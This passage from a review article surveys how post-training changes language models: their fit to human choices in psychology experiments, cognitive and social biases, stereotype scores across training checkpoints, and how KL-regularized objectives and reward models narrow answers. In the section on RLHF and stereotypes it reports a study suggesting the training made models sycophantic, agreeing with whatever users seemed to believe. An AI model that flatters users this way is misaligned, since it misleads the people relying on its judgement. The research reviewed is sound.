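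The base model's result could again be due to noisy answers. Centaur is a more informative comparison because it was trained to answer questions from experiments. It does not show the two biases, so learning to answer such questions is apparently not enough to produce them. Something about chatbot training in particular seems to be responsible.

Maier blames training on people's ratings of answers. This is plausible, because a rater who sees one answer at a time can't notice that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question were worded differently, and may think "don't" is the safer thing for a chatbot to say. But the comparison covers all of Meta's post-training in one model family, so supervised fine-tuning on cautious example answers could have had the same effect. The paper says only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

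### Predicting what people choose

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict everything people did in many experiments, whereas a bias test looks for one particular error. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, on tasks ranging from gambling and memory to moral judgement and grammar. Each record is a text transcript of one person's whole session.

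In one experiment, people see strings of letters and press E for a real English word or R for anything else. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but pressed R for "seaplane". A good model of people has to allow for such mistakes. Its predictions are scored by negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual response, averaged over all responses. A model that gave R a probability of 30% after "seaplane" gets a penalty of −ln 0.30, or 1.2. A second model that gave R only 2%, because "seaplane" is obviously a word, gets a penalty of 3.9. The second model's penalty is larger because it predicted this person's response less accurately, even though it is better at English.

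Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The post-trained model was worse in almost every pair. They report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

| Type of post-training | Average d (positive means less human-like) |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 |
| Training to reason step by step | 0.14 |
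| Training to process images | 0.07 |

These effects are consistent but very small, since psychologists usually call even a d of 0.2 small. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen penalty from the post-trained model would be higher than one from the base model about 53% of the time.

The gap has also grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, so the growth doesn't come from worse pretraining. More extensive post-training could explain it, including the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that Lambert expects to keep expanding. However, the researchers compared generations only in the Qwen family and did not measure the effect of each stage separately.

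One explanation is that post-trained models assign too much probability to their top answer. Suppose 60% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 99% has a penalty of 1.85. Both models rank A first, so both predict the right option 60% of the time. If overconfidence were the full explanation, post-trained models would have the same accuracy as base models and differ only in likelihood.

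Binz and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy on the experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models did worse there too. Post-training had changed which options the models gave the highest probability, as well as how confident they were. Greater certainty therefore can't be the only cause of the gap, though it may still explain a large part of it. To measure how much, researchers could flatten the post-trained models' probabilities until these models were as uncertain as the base models, then compare likelihoods again.

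The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. All the main results come from plain text without a chat template, which suited even the post-trained models best. With their own templates they did worse, especially the Qwen3 models. (Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to the predictions.)

Post-training lowered the fit in every area of psychology, most of all in reasoning and language tasks. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models have picked up human shortcuts and errors from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites them. Earlier work on reading found something similar. People slow down at words that are hard to predict, so a model's next-word probabilities can predict reading behaviour. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2024), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found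 that instruction-tuned models were often worse at this than base models. Better prompts helped, but the tuned models still did worse than small base models.

### Fine-tuning on human choices

Further training does not always make a model less human-like. Centaur, the model without the two moral biases, is a counterexample. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The training counted only the tokens where a person had responded, so the model learned to predict the choices and not the instructions around them. It added new parameters amounting to only 0.15% of the model and took about five days on a single graphics processor.

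For participants left out of its training data, Centaur's average prediction penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the base model and 0.56 for specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, up from 56% for the base model.

Centaur had also learned something more general than the answers to those experiments. Its training data included a well-known learning task about spaceships that look for treasure, and it also did better than the base model on a version with magic carpets (0.51 against 0.63). It did better on logical reasoning too (1.65 against 1.92), which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training. In the 2026 paper, the improvement on the new tasks in Psych-201 was d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), which is larger than the average loss from any of the three kinds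 of ordinary post-training.

Centaur's training is a form of supervised fine-tuning, the same basic method that developers use to make assistants. But Centaur learned from whatever people did in experiments, rather than from answers that someone considered good.

### What people should do and what they do

Economists and psychologists distinguish normative theories, which describe how people should decide, from descriptive ones, which describe how they actually do. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models normative. If so, an aligned model should predict people's decisions well when they follow normative theory and badly when they don't.

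The study tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value every round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who knows whether the product is good and profits from every sale. People also negotiated over a price and played two simple games in which both players choose between two options ten times. One was the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

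The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's predicted probabilities and what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They also tested the models on decisions with no history, which were simple games played only once and choices between two lotteries.

| Task | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
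| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two-option games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Two-option games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people better than aligned models in the games with several rounds, by 213 comparisons to 22, and aligned models did better on the other two tasks. The totals are smaller than 120 per task because the researchers dropped pairs that rarely gave valid answers or in which neither model predicted people well. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's median lead in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining, which is very large, and 0.11 in the two-option games.

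The same reversal appears within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models beat base models 61 to 32 at predicting human decisions, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Persuasion and negotiation showed the same shift. This evidence is useful because the people and games are the same across rounds, whereas the one-round games and the lotteries came from other datasets.

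In the main comparison, where the base models received plain text and the aligned models received their chat templates, the base models won by 9.7 to 1. Their lead fell to 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the template, so the difference in format accounted for only part of it. Other changes to the prompt did little to help the aligned models catch up. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a human would do, and 100 of 106 when it described the player as selfish.

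To test the normative explanation, Shapira and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium of each one-round game, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Game theory's standard prediction is that people will play this equilibrium. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, so the theory describes these games fairly well. The aligned models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models', with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28.

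The researchers also argue, correctly it seems, that post-training did not make the models worse at everything, because they won the one-round games and would otherwise have lost those too.

Norms are a less certain explanation for the losses in longer games. From the second round on, the prompt contains the person's own earlier decisions. A base model is trained to continue text, and someone who has turned down three low offers will probably turn down the fourth. An aligned model may treat each round more like a new request for a sensible answer. It would then predict less accurately than the base model as soon as there was a history to continue, whether or not the person's behaviour broke any norm. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history among the possible causes but do not determine whether it is responsible.

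The lottery results make this alternative more plausible. People's choices between lotteries often depart from normative theory, with the certainty effect as the standard example, yet aligned models predicted them better. Perhaps tuning helped by strengthening the certainty effect, as it did in the 2023 study, rather than by making models more rational. Psych-201 also includes choices between lotteries, but there post-training reduced the fit. One difference is that Psych-201 gives the model each person's earlier choices, while Shapira and colleagues presented every lottery on its own and compared the model with the share of people who chose each option. Running the long games without the person's earlier decisions, or with someone else's in their place, would help separate the two explanations.

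### More biased and less like people

Binz and colleagues write that human-like biases tend to give way to more rational behaviour in models with more post-training. They cite Cheung and colleagues, among others, in support, but that paper found that chatbot training strengthens omission bias. The 2023 results also conflict with the claim. However, some bias scores can rise while the fit to human behaviour gets worse, because the two measures capture different things.

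A bias score is the difference in a model's choices between two conditions, while the likelihood depends on how often the model picks each option in each condition. In a hypothetical certainty-effect experiment, 40% of people choose the $3,000 option when both options are risky, and 70% choose it when it is certain. The table compares three models, scored from the probabilities they assign to the options. The first row shows the penalty for a model that matches people exactly.

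| | Chooses $3,000, both risky | Chooses $3,000, certain | Bias score | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Model that flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Model with a human-sized bias | 65% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Model with an exaggerated bias | 1% | 99% | 0.98 | 1.62 |

The coin-flipping model has no bias and predicts people's choices almost as well as possible. The model with exactly the human amount of bias predicts them worse, because it assigns too high a probability to the $3,000 option in both conditions. The model with the exaggerated bias makes the characteristic human error, but too consistently to resemble a group of people. If post-training turned a model like the first into one like the third, the model would appear more human on a bias test but less human on Psych-201.

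In the strategic games, if a model gives every offer the same extra 20 points of probability, its likelihood changes but its correlation with people's decisions doesn't. The correlation falls only if the model's predictions follow those decisions less closely. A general lean towards "accept" or "no" therefore can't explain the results from the games. They are evidence of a change in how closely the predictions follow people's decisions, which neither a bias score nor a likelihood would isolate.

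The tests also cover different behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues started with three biases known to psychologists, while Psych-201 includes hundreds of experiments, most of which don't involve a well-known bias. A model can pick up the certainty effect and still become worse at predicting which letter strings people mistake for non-words. The preference for "no" is a bias in the ordinary sense of a systematic error, but people hardly have it, so a model that acquires it becomes less like them.

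Whether a less human model is a worse one depends on what it is used for. A researcher who wants simulated participants for an experiment should probably start from a base model or something like Centaur. Someone who wants pension advice does not need a model that reproduces the average saver's mistakes. Even for advice, fewer biases need not mean better decisions. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people's shortcuts often work well, and proposes judging each bias by how well it performs in practice. The certainty effect might sometimes pass that test, but a habit of saying no to both "should I leave?" and "should I stay?" would not, because the advice then depends on how the user phrased the question.

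## Stereotypes in open answers and in indirect tests

A chatbot that says men don't make better leaders than women may still suggest that Ben run the management workshop and Julia the wedding workshop. Researchers therefore measure social bias in several ways. The choice of test largely determines whether post-training seems to remove bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

### Three ways to measure a stereotype

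One way is to count how often a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, as with the "lazy" and "diligent" Italians. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". StereoSet adds a nonsense sentence, as in "The chess player was Asian", "The chess player was Hispanic" and "The chess player was fox", to check that the model can tell sense from nonsense. Long sentences are less probable than short ones, so Yahia and colleagues adjust for length:

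preference = (log-probability of the sentence) / (length in bytes)

These tests suit base models because they don't require the model to answer a question or follow a format. But a model without any bias doesn't always score 50%. Before any training, when it couldn't have absorbed any stereotypes, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs overall and only 21% on the pairs about religion. An untrained model gives all tokens much the same probability, so its score probably depends on how many tokens each word takes up.

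BBQ, a question-answering test, describes a situation and asks something that the text leaves open. In one item, a janitor and a scientist are discussing how they came to their jobs, and the question is which of them failed classes in high school. The right answer is that nobody can tell. (Another version adds that the janitor failed some classes, and then "the janitor" is right.) For the open version, the score is:

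bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 open questions right and names the stereotyped person in 15 of the other 20. Its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 15/20 − 1), or 0.1. A model that picks letters at random scores 0 because it names each person equally often, so a score near 0 doesn't rule out bias. Yahia and colleagues ran into this problem with the two smaller OLMo 2 models, which strongly favoured particular letters. These models scored close to 0 on BBQ even when the sentence tests showed a clear bias.

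Many indirect tests copy the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words with two keys and tend to be faster when the pairing fits a stereotype. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, turned this into a prompt. The model gets a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group names after each. With "girl", "boy" and a list of school subjects, the score is:

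bias = (humanities as a share of the girl's subjects) + (sciences as a share of the boy's subjects) − 1

In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave the girl five humanities and two sciences and the boy the reverse, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Complete separation would score 1 and an even mix 0. Besides word-list tests, the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers tests for implicit bias in free text and in decisions about people.

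### Bias scores from pretraining to the finished assistant

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, including three sizes of OLMo 2 at every stage of training. The table follows the smallest one through the 1,677 pairs in CrowS-Pairs. (Mid-training is a shorter phase between pretraining and post-training.)

| Point in training | Pairs with the stereotype preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|
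| Untrained | 773 | 46.1% |
| After 7% of pretraining | 974 | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 1,001 | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 1,002 | 59.7% |
| After SFT | 991 | 59.1% |
| After DPO | 1,005 | 59.9% |
| After the last reinforcement learning stage | 1,001 | 59.7% |

The model acquired nearly all of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining, with about two thirds of the rise in the first 0.5%. All of post-training changed the total by one pair. Bias also rose early and then leveled off on StereoSet and in the larger models.

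The total hides some movement in both directions:

| Type of stereotype (pairs) | Untrained | End of mid-training | After SFT | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour (508) | 52.6% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| Gender (320) | 56.9% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Nationality (216) | 38.4% | 53.2% | 56.5% | 57.9% |
| Religion (111) | 20.7% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Sexual orientation (93) | 28.0% | 48.4% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

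Post-training lowered the score for race and raised it for gender and nationality, so the changes roughly cancelled out. Each change is tentative because it rests on fewer than 20 pairs. When a score changed, SFT usually had a larger effect than DPO, as Bhatia and colleagues found for political stances. Training more than doubled the religion score, to 44%. Without the untrained score, that result would suggest only a slight preference against stereotypes, and the increase would be missed.

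Pretraining data made a larger difference than post-training did. Among 25 models of the same size that differed only in their pretraining data, CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Scores also varied among ten small Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, by 19 percentage points for stereotypes about physical appearance but by only 4 overall.

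### Words that appear together

Yahia and colleagues suspect that a model learns stereotypes in the same way as it learns that "salt" goes with "pepper". To test this, they counted how often the words in each pair of sentences appear within 40 words of each other in pretraining text, and compared the counts with chance:

association = log₂ (observed rate / rate expected by chance)

If "lazy" appeared near "Italy" twice as often as expected by chance, its association would be 1. If "diligent" appeared there half as often as expected, its association would be −1. The text would then favour the stereotype by the difference, which is 2.

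The researchers then checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more in the pairs where the text favoured it more, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no such link. It became reliable after about 2,000 training steps in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in OLMo it remained after post-training.

They also report that bias and general language ability rose together, with a correlation of 0.90 across the pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. This is weaker evidence, because any two measures that rise early in training and then level off will be correlated. The word counts are more convincing because they predict which stereotypes a model prefers, not only when its bias appears.

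### Moving activations between base and instruct models

A flat score could still hide a change in how the network produces its answer. Yahia and colleagues looked for one in three pairs of base and instruct models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model normally and measure how strongly it prefers the stereotyped sentence.
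2. Add random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", and measure the preference again.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activation at one word in one layer, and see how much of the preference returns.

recovered share = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

For gender stereotypes in the base version of OLMo 2, noise lowered the preference from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the group word in the first layer raised it to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the loss.

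The researchers then took the restored activation from the other model in the pair. The base model's activation worked about as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own, and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, using the other model's activation changed the recovered share by at most 0.024. Post-training apparently left this part of the mechanism in place.

Post-training barely changed these networks, which makes this result less surprising. The typical similarity between the weights of a base model and its instruct version was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In the OLMo gender example, the noise removed only 40% of the preference. The rest must have another source, which the experiment doesn't identify. One of the two describing words may be more common, for example.

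The strength of the preference increased reliably in three of the nine combinations of model and stereotype type, by 8% for gender and 14% for profession in OLMo 2, and by 10% for profession in Qwen2.5. It did not change reliably in the other six.

The researchers conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, which seems right for sentence probabilities. But people write stereotyped sentences, and a good text predictor has to give them a realistic probability. Post-training adjusts the model's replies to users, so it should do little to change the probability of a sentence that an assistant would never write. The flat scores are good evidence that knowledge of stereotypes survives post-training, but much weaker evidence about how an assistant treats people.

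### Asking whether a stereotype is true

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that RLHF increased overt stereotypes. Researchers often assume that it suppresses them, as in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a later paper on clinical decisions. Li and colleagues trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from a dataset of helpful and harmless answers that Anthropic had released, first with SFT and then with either DPO or PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF with a reward model.

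At each stage of training, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements. The share of "yes" answers rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers suggest that the training made the models sycophantic, so that they agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe.

A simpler possibility is that the models learned to say yes more often. In another test, the researchers asked them whether each of 983 immoral actions was against human morality. The share of mistaken "no" answers fell from 57% to about 39%, which they count as an improvement in ethics. A model that says yes more often would look more prejudiced on the first test and more moral on this one. Reversed items, such as harmless actions and statements that contradict the stereotypes, would have settled whether this explains the results.

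In *Aligned but Blind*, the aligned Llama 3 70B endorsed openly stated racial stereotypes 8.1% of the time, compared with 49.6% for its base version. But the aligned Llama 3 8B still endorsed them 61.1% of the time, so the rate seems to depend on model size.

### Assistants that pass the open tests

In an open test of bias, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 BBQ questions that can't be answered from the text, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other aligned models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B Chat, their indirect tests, which cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

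On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested with word lists. Larger models tended to show more bias. In one example, GPT-4 sorted all eight pleasant words under "white" and all eight unpleasant words under "black".

The decision tests are closer to what an assistant might really do. The model writes short profiles of two people and then decides which of two options each person gets. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the bias was weaker than in the word lists, and they refused about a fifth of the time.

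These tasks can make a slight preference look large. A model that only slightly favours one of two candidates for an executive job may choose that candidate every time. Bai and colleagues chose such comparisons because psychologists have found that they reveal implicit bias better than judging each candidate alone. The design is reasonable, since real hiring also involves comparisons, but the score measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong.

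Their results show that an assistant can pass open tests and still make biased choices, much as its answers to a personality questionnaire can fail to predict its behaviour. Because they tested no base models, the results can't show whether post-training reduced, increased or preserved the bias.

### Judging people by their dialect

The published version of the dialect study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. The researchers paired tweets with translations into standard English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They then measured how much more probable an adjective such as "lazy" was after the original tweet than after its translation. Further tests with other dialects and with garbled text suggested that a general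 bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

The models' decisions also changed with the dialect. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

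Hofmann and colleagues estimated the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. Favourability scores range from −2 to 2, and strength measures how closely the model links stereotyped adjectives with the group.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly: favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Asked openly: strength of stereotypes | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| From dialect: favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |
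| From dialect: strength of stereotypes | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both changes in the open answers were significant and neither change in the dialect results was, as the surface account predicts. Hofmann and colleagues plausibly suggest that this pattern arises because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

GPT-3 is a predecessor of GPT-3.5 and not its exact base model, so other differences between the models could have affected the comparison. The test also used only nine prompts per model, so the size of the change is uncertain. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, the true change in the strength of the dialect stereotypes could be anything from a small fall of about 0.02 to a substantial rise of about 0.09, though human feedback clearly didn't remove the prejudice.

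### "Black" as a race and as a colour

The strongest claim is that alignment increases implicit bias. *Aligned but Blind* supports it with a proper comparison of base and aligned models, reporting that biased matches rose from 64.1% in the base version of Llama 3 70B to 91.4% in the aligned version. The test pairs "black" and "white" with words for good and bad qualities, guilt and innocence, and weapons and harmless objects.

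Part of the rise could come from the base model guessing. If it answered at random on two thirds of the prompts and exactly like the aligned model on the rest, it would score about 64%. The association would then be equally strong in both models, but only the aligned one would express it consistently.

The researchers argue instead that the aligned model takes "black" and "white" to mean colours. When they added a word to make clear that the prompt was about colour, the rate hardly changed, at 93.6%. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected by chance. They argue that safety training takes effect only when the model represents race, and that alignment has made the model less likely to represent race when the meaning is unclear.

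They looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B using another form of activation patching. They copied the activation for "black" or "white" into a prompt that asks whether a word refers to race or colour. A positive score means the copied activation pushed the answer towards colour.

| Words in the indirect test | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| "black" and "white", marked as colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
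| Names that suggest race | −0.04 | −0.35 |

The aligned model treated the ambiguous words as colours. The researchers take the base model's scores to mean that it was aware of both meanings. But the base model scored almost the same for names as for words marked as colours, so perhaps it just couldn't answer the question. In that case, alignment made the model better at telling race and colour apart, rather than reducing its attention to race.

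Two interventions on the aligned 8B model support the researchers' explanation. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt about race lowered the rate of biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%. The first result is easier to interpret, because the fine-tuning answers about racial inequality may have taught the model to be careful about race in general. However, the first intervention removed only about half of the excess over 50%.

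If the model treats "black" and "white" as colours, however, it is doubtful that the test measures racial prejudice. English links black with evil and white with innocence in many phrases that have nothing to do with people. The researchers count a match as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, which makes sense if the concern is how readers will interpret it. But such matches don't show that the aligned model has a stronger hidden prejudice against Black people, and the result with names suggests otherwise. Bai and colleagues also found their strongest racial associations with the words "black" and "dark", weaker ones with African and Arab names, and none with Asian or Hispanic names.

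### Hidden or removed

The dialect study is the best evidence that post-training hides bias without removing it. It found a large improvement in open answers but none in indirect ones, on a test whose wording never mentions race. However, it had no exact base model for comparison. The sentence tests compare the same model before and after post-training, and they show that the learned associations remain almost unchanged. Post-training therefore probably leaves most stereotypes in the network. The evidence that it also strengthens them is much weaker, because it depends mainly on two ambiguous words.

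Some measurements show a real reduction in bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". The completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but this was true of only some of the models with instruction or preference tuning. The prompts don't ask for an opinion about any group, so the reduction is less likely to come from rehearsed answers to sensitive questions than it would be if the models were asked directly.

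Better open answers can also benefit the people they affect. If an assistant stops guessing that the janitor failed at school, it treats janitors better in that situation, even if the association remains in its weights. The association can fairly be called "hidden" when it still affects something else the assistant does. The hiring and courtroom tasks suggest that this happens, although the effects there are smaller than one would expect from the word lists.

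The surface account fits the results on stereotypes better than the results on decisions, where post-training changed what the models chose. But the persona account can also explain the stereotype results, because a polite professional can sincerely reject a stereotype and still judge people by how they speak.

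## What the training objective and reward models favour

Researchers can test a finished model to see what post-training did. For preference optimization, they can also calculate what training should do, because the objective has an exact solution. That solution depends on the starting model (usually the model after SFT) and the reward.

### Reward against distance from the starting model

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the usual objective as:

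average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β is the price of moving. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β there means more change, not less.)

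The model that does best on this objective follows a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

DPO aims at the same solution.

If the reward falls by β with each step up a 1-to-5 rating scale for the item "I worry about things", the old probabilities of the five ratings are multiplied by 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02, then rescaled to sum to one. A second hypothetical example uses a different model and an item that it mostly rejects, with the reward rising by β with each step.

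| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| First model, after | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Second model, before | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Second model, after | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The first model becomes calmer and more consistent, which is the pattern that Han and colleagues found for neuroticism. It doesn't answer 1 every time, because that would cost too much in KL:

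| First model | Average reward | KL | Reward minus β × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −2.0β | 0 | −2.0β |
| The solution | −0.7β | 0.6 | −1.3β |
| Always answers 1 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.9β |

Training made the second model's answers more varied, moving them from nearly all one option to a spread across the scale. So the objective often narrows a model's answers, but not always.

Stronger training may reverse this widening. If the developer cuts β to a third and keeps the same rewards, the second model's mean rises to 4.9 and its variance falls to about 0.12. Gentle training increases the variance when the starting distribution's longer tail is on the side the reward favours, but strong enough training always reduces it, provided a single option has the highest reward.

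### Why several good answers tend to become one

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings are on the narrow side of this. Their argument compares two answers, A and B, under the solution:

new ratio of A to B = old ratio × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equal probability, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. With β at 0.001, reportedly a common value, the solution makes A about 10^43 times as probable as B. The model would then almost never produce B, even though a person might see almost no difference in quality between the two answers.

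If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the old ratio doesn't change. This is normal in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer earns the same reward. A correct answer that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer, whatever the value of β.

Two good answers with different rewards end up equally probable only at one value of β. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the rewards were 0.75 and 1.0, and the starting model gave the first answer nearly seven times the probability of the second. The answers become equally probable at a β of about 0.13. At higher values the first answer is more probable, and at lower values the second is. Several modes (separate groups of highly probable answers) can therefore survive, but ordinary training isn't designed to balance them. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good answers that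 are improbable under the starting model, and report that this improved both quality and diversity in language models.

Papers disagree somewhat about the role of the KL penalty in mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and concludes that it prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10^-43 will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. That fits the formula, since without the penalty the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer.

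All this describes training that reaches its optimum. Real runs stop earlier, and a network can't adjust each answer's probability separately. The argument also holds only if the reward differs between the answers in question. If a reward model scores only politeness, and the language model can say equally politely that it loves parties or that it hates them, the optimum leaves the relative probability of the two answers unchanged. The narrowing account therefore depends largely on whether reward models score answers differently based on the personality and opinions they express.

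### Averaging over people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is asking and whoever did the judging. The standard way to fit it, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If 80% of annotators prefer A, the fitted difference is the logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39. Putting that into the solution for a model that started evenly divided gives:

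| β | Share of A after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' split, but the method doesn't require that value, and smaller values push a majority towards unanimity. This is a possible mechanism for the loss of variety that Sorensen and colleagues hypothesised, at least on questions where the annotators' majority is visible in the data.

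The scores also don't reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer ones a lot. If users had instead rated how useful each answer was to them, the average could have favoured mentioning the grant.

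When there are more than two answers, the highest-ranked one need not be anyone's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this kind of training ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer. Suppose annotators compare three replies to a question about immigration: one in favour, one against, and one saying that reasonable people disagree. Of the annotators, 40% like the favourable reply best and the hostile one least, 40% have the reverse ranking, and 20% like the balanced reply best and split evenly over the other two. The balanced reply ranks highest, with a Borda count of 60% against 45% for each of the others, although only 20% of annotators like it best.

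| Reply | First choice of | Average chance of beating another reply |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 40% | 45% |
| Against | 40% | 45% |
| Balanced | 20% | 60% |

The balanced reply gets the highest reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note the classic complaint that this rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents. Annotators who mostly have firm views could therefore produce a cautious assistant.

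Developers commonly collect several annotators' judgements of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, so a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous one in the training data. Keeping all the judgements may not fix this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models scored the two answers about as far apart in contested pairs as in pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label.

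### Freedom and love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that a reward model's scores reflect the language model it was built from as well as human choices. They studied ten leading open reward models, each built on a Llama or a Gemma model, and recorded how each one scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had found that two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave different words the highest score. The Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model "Love".

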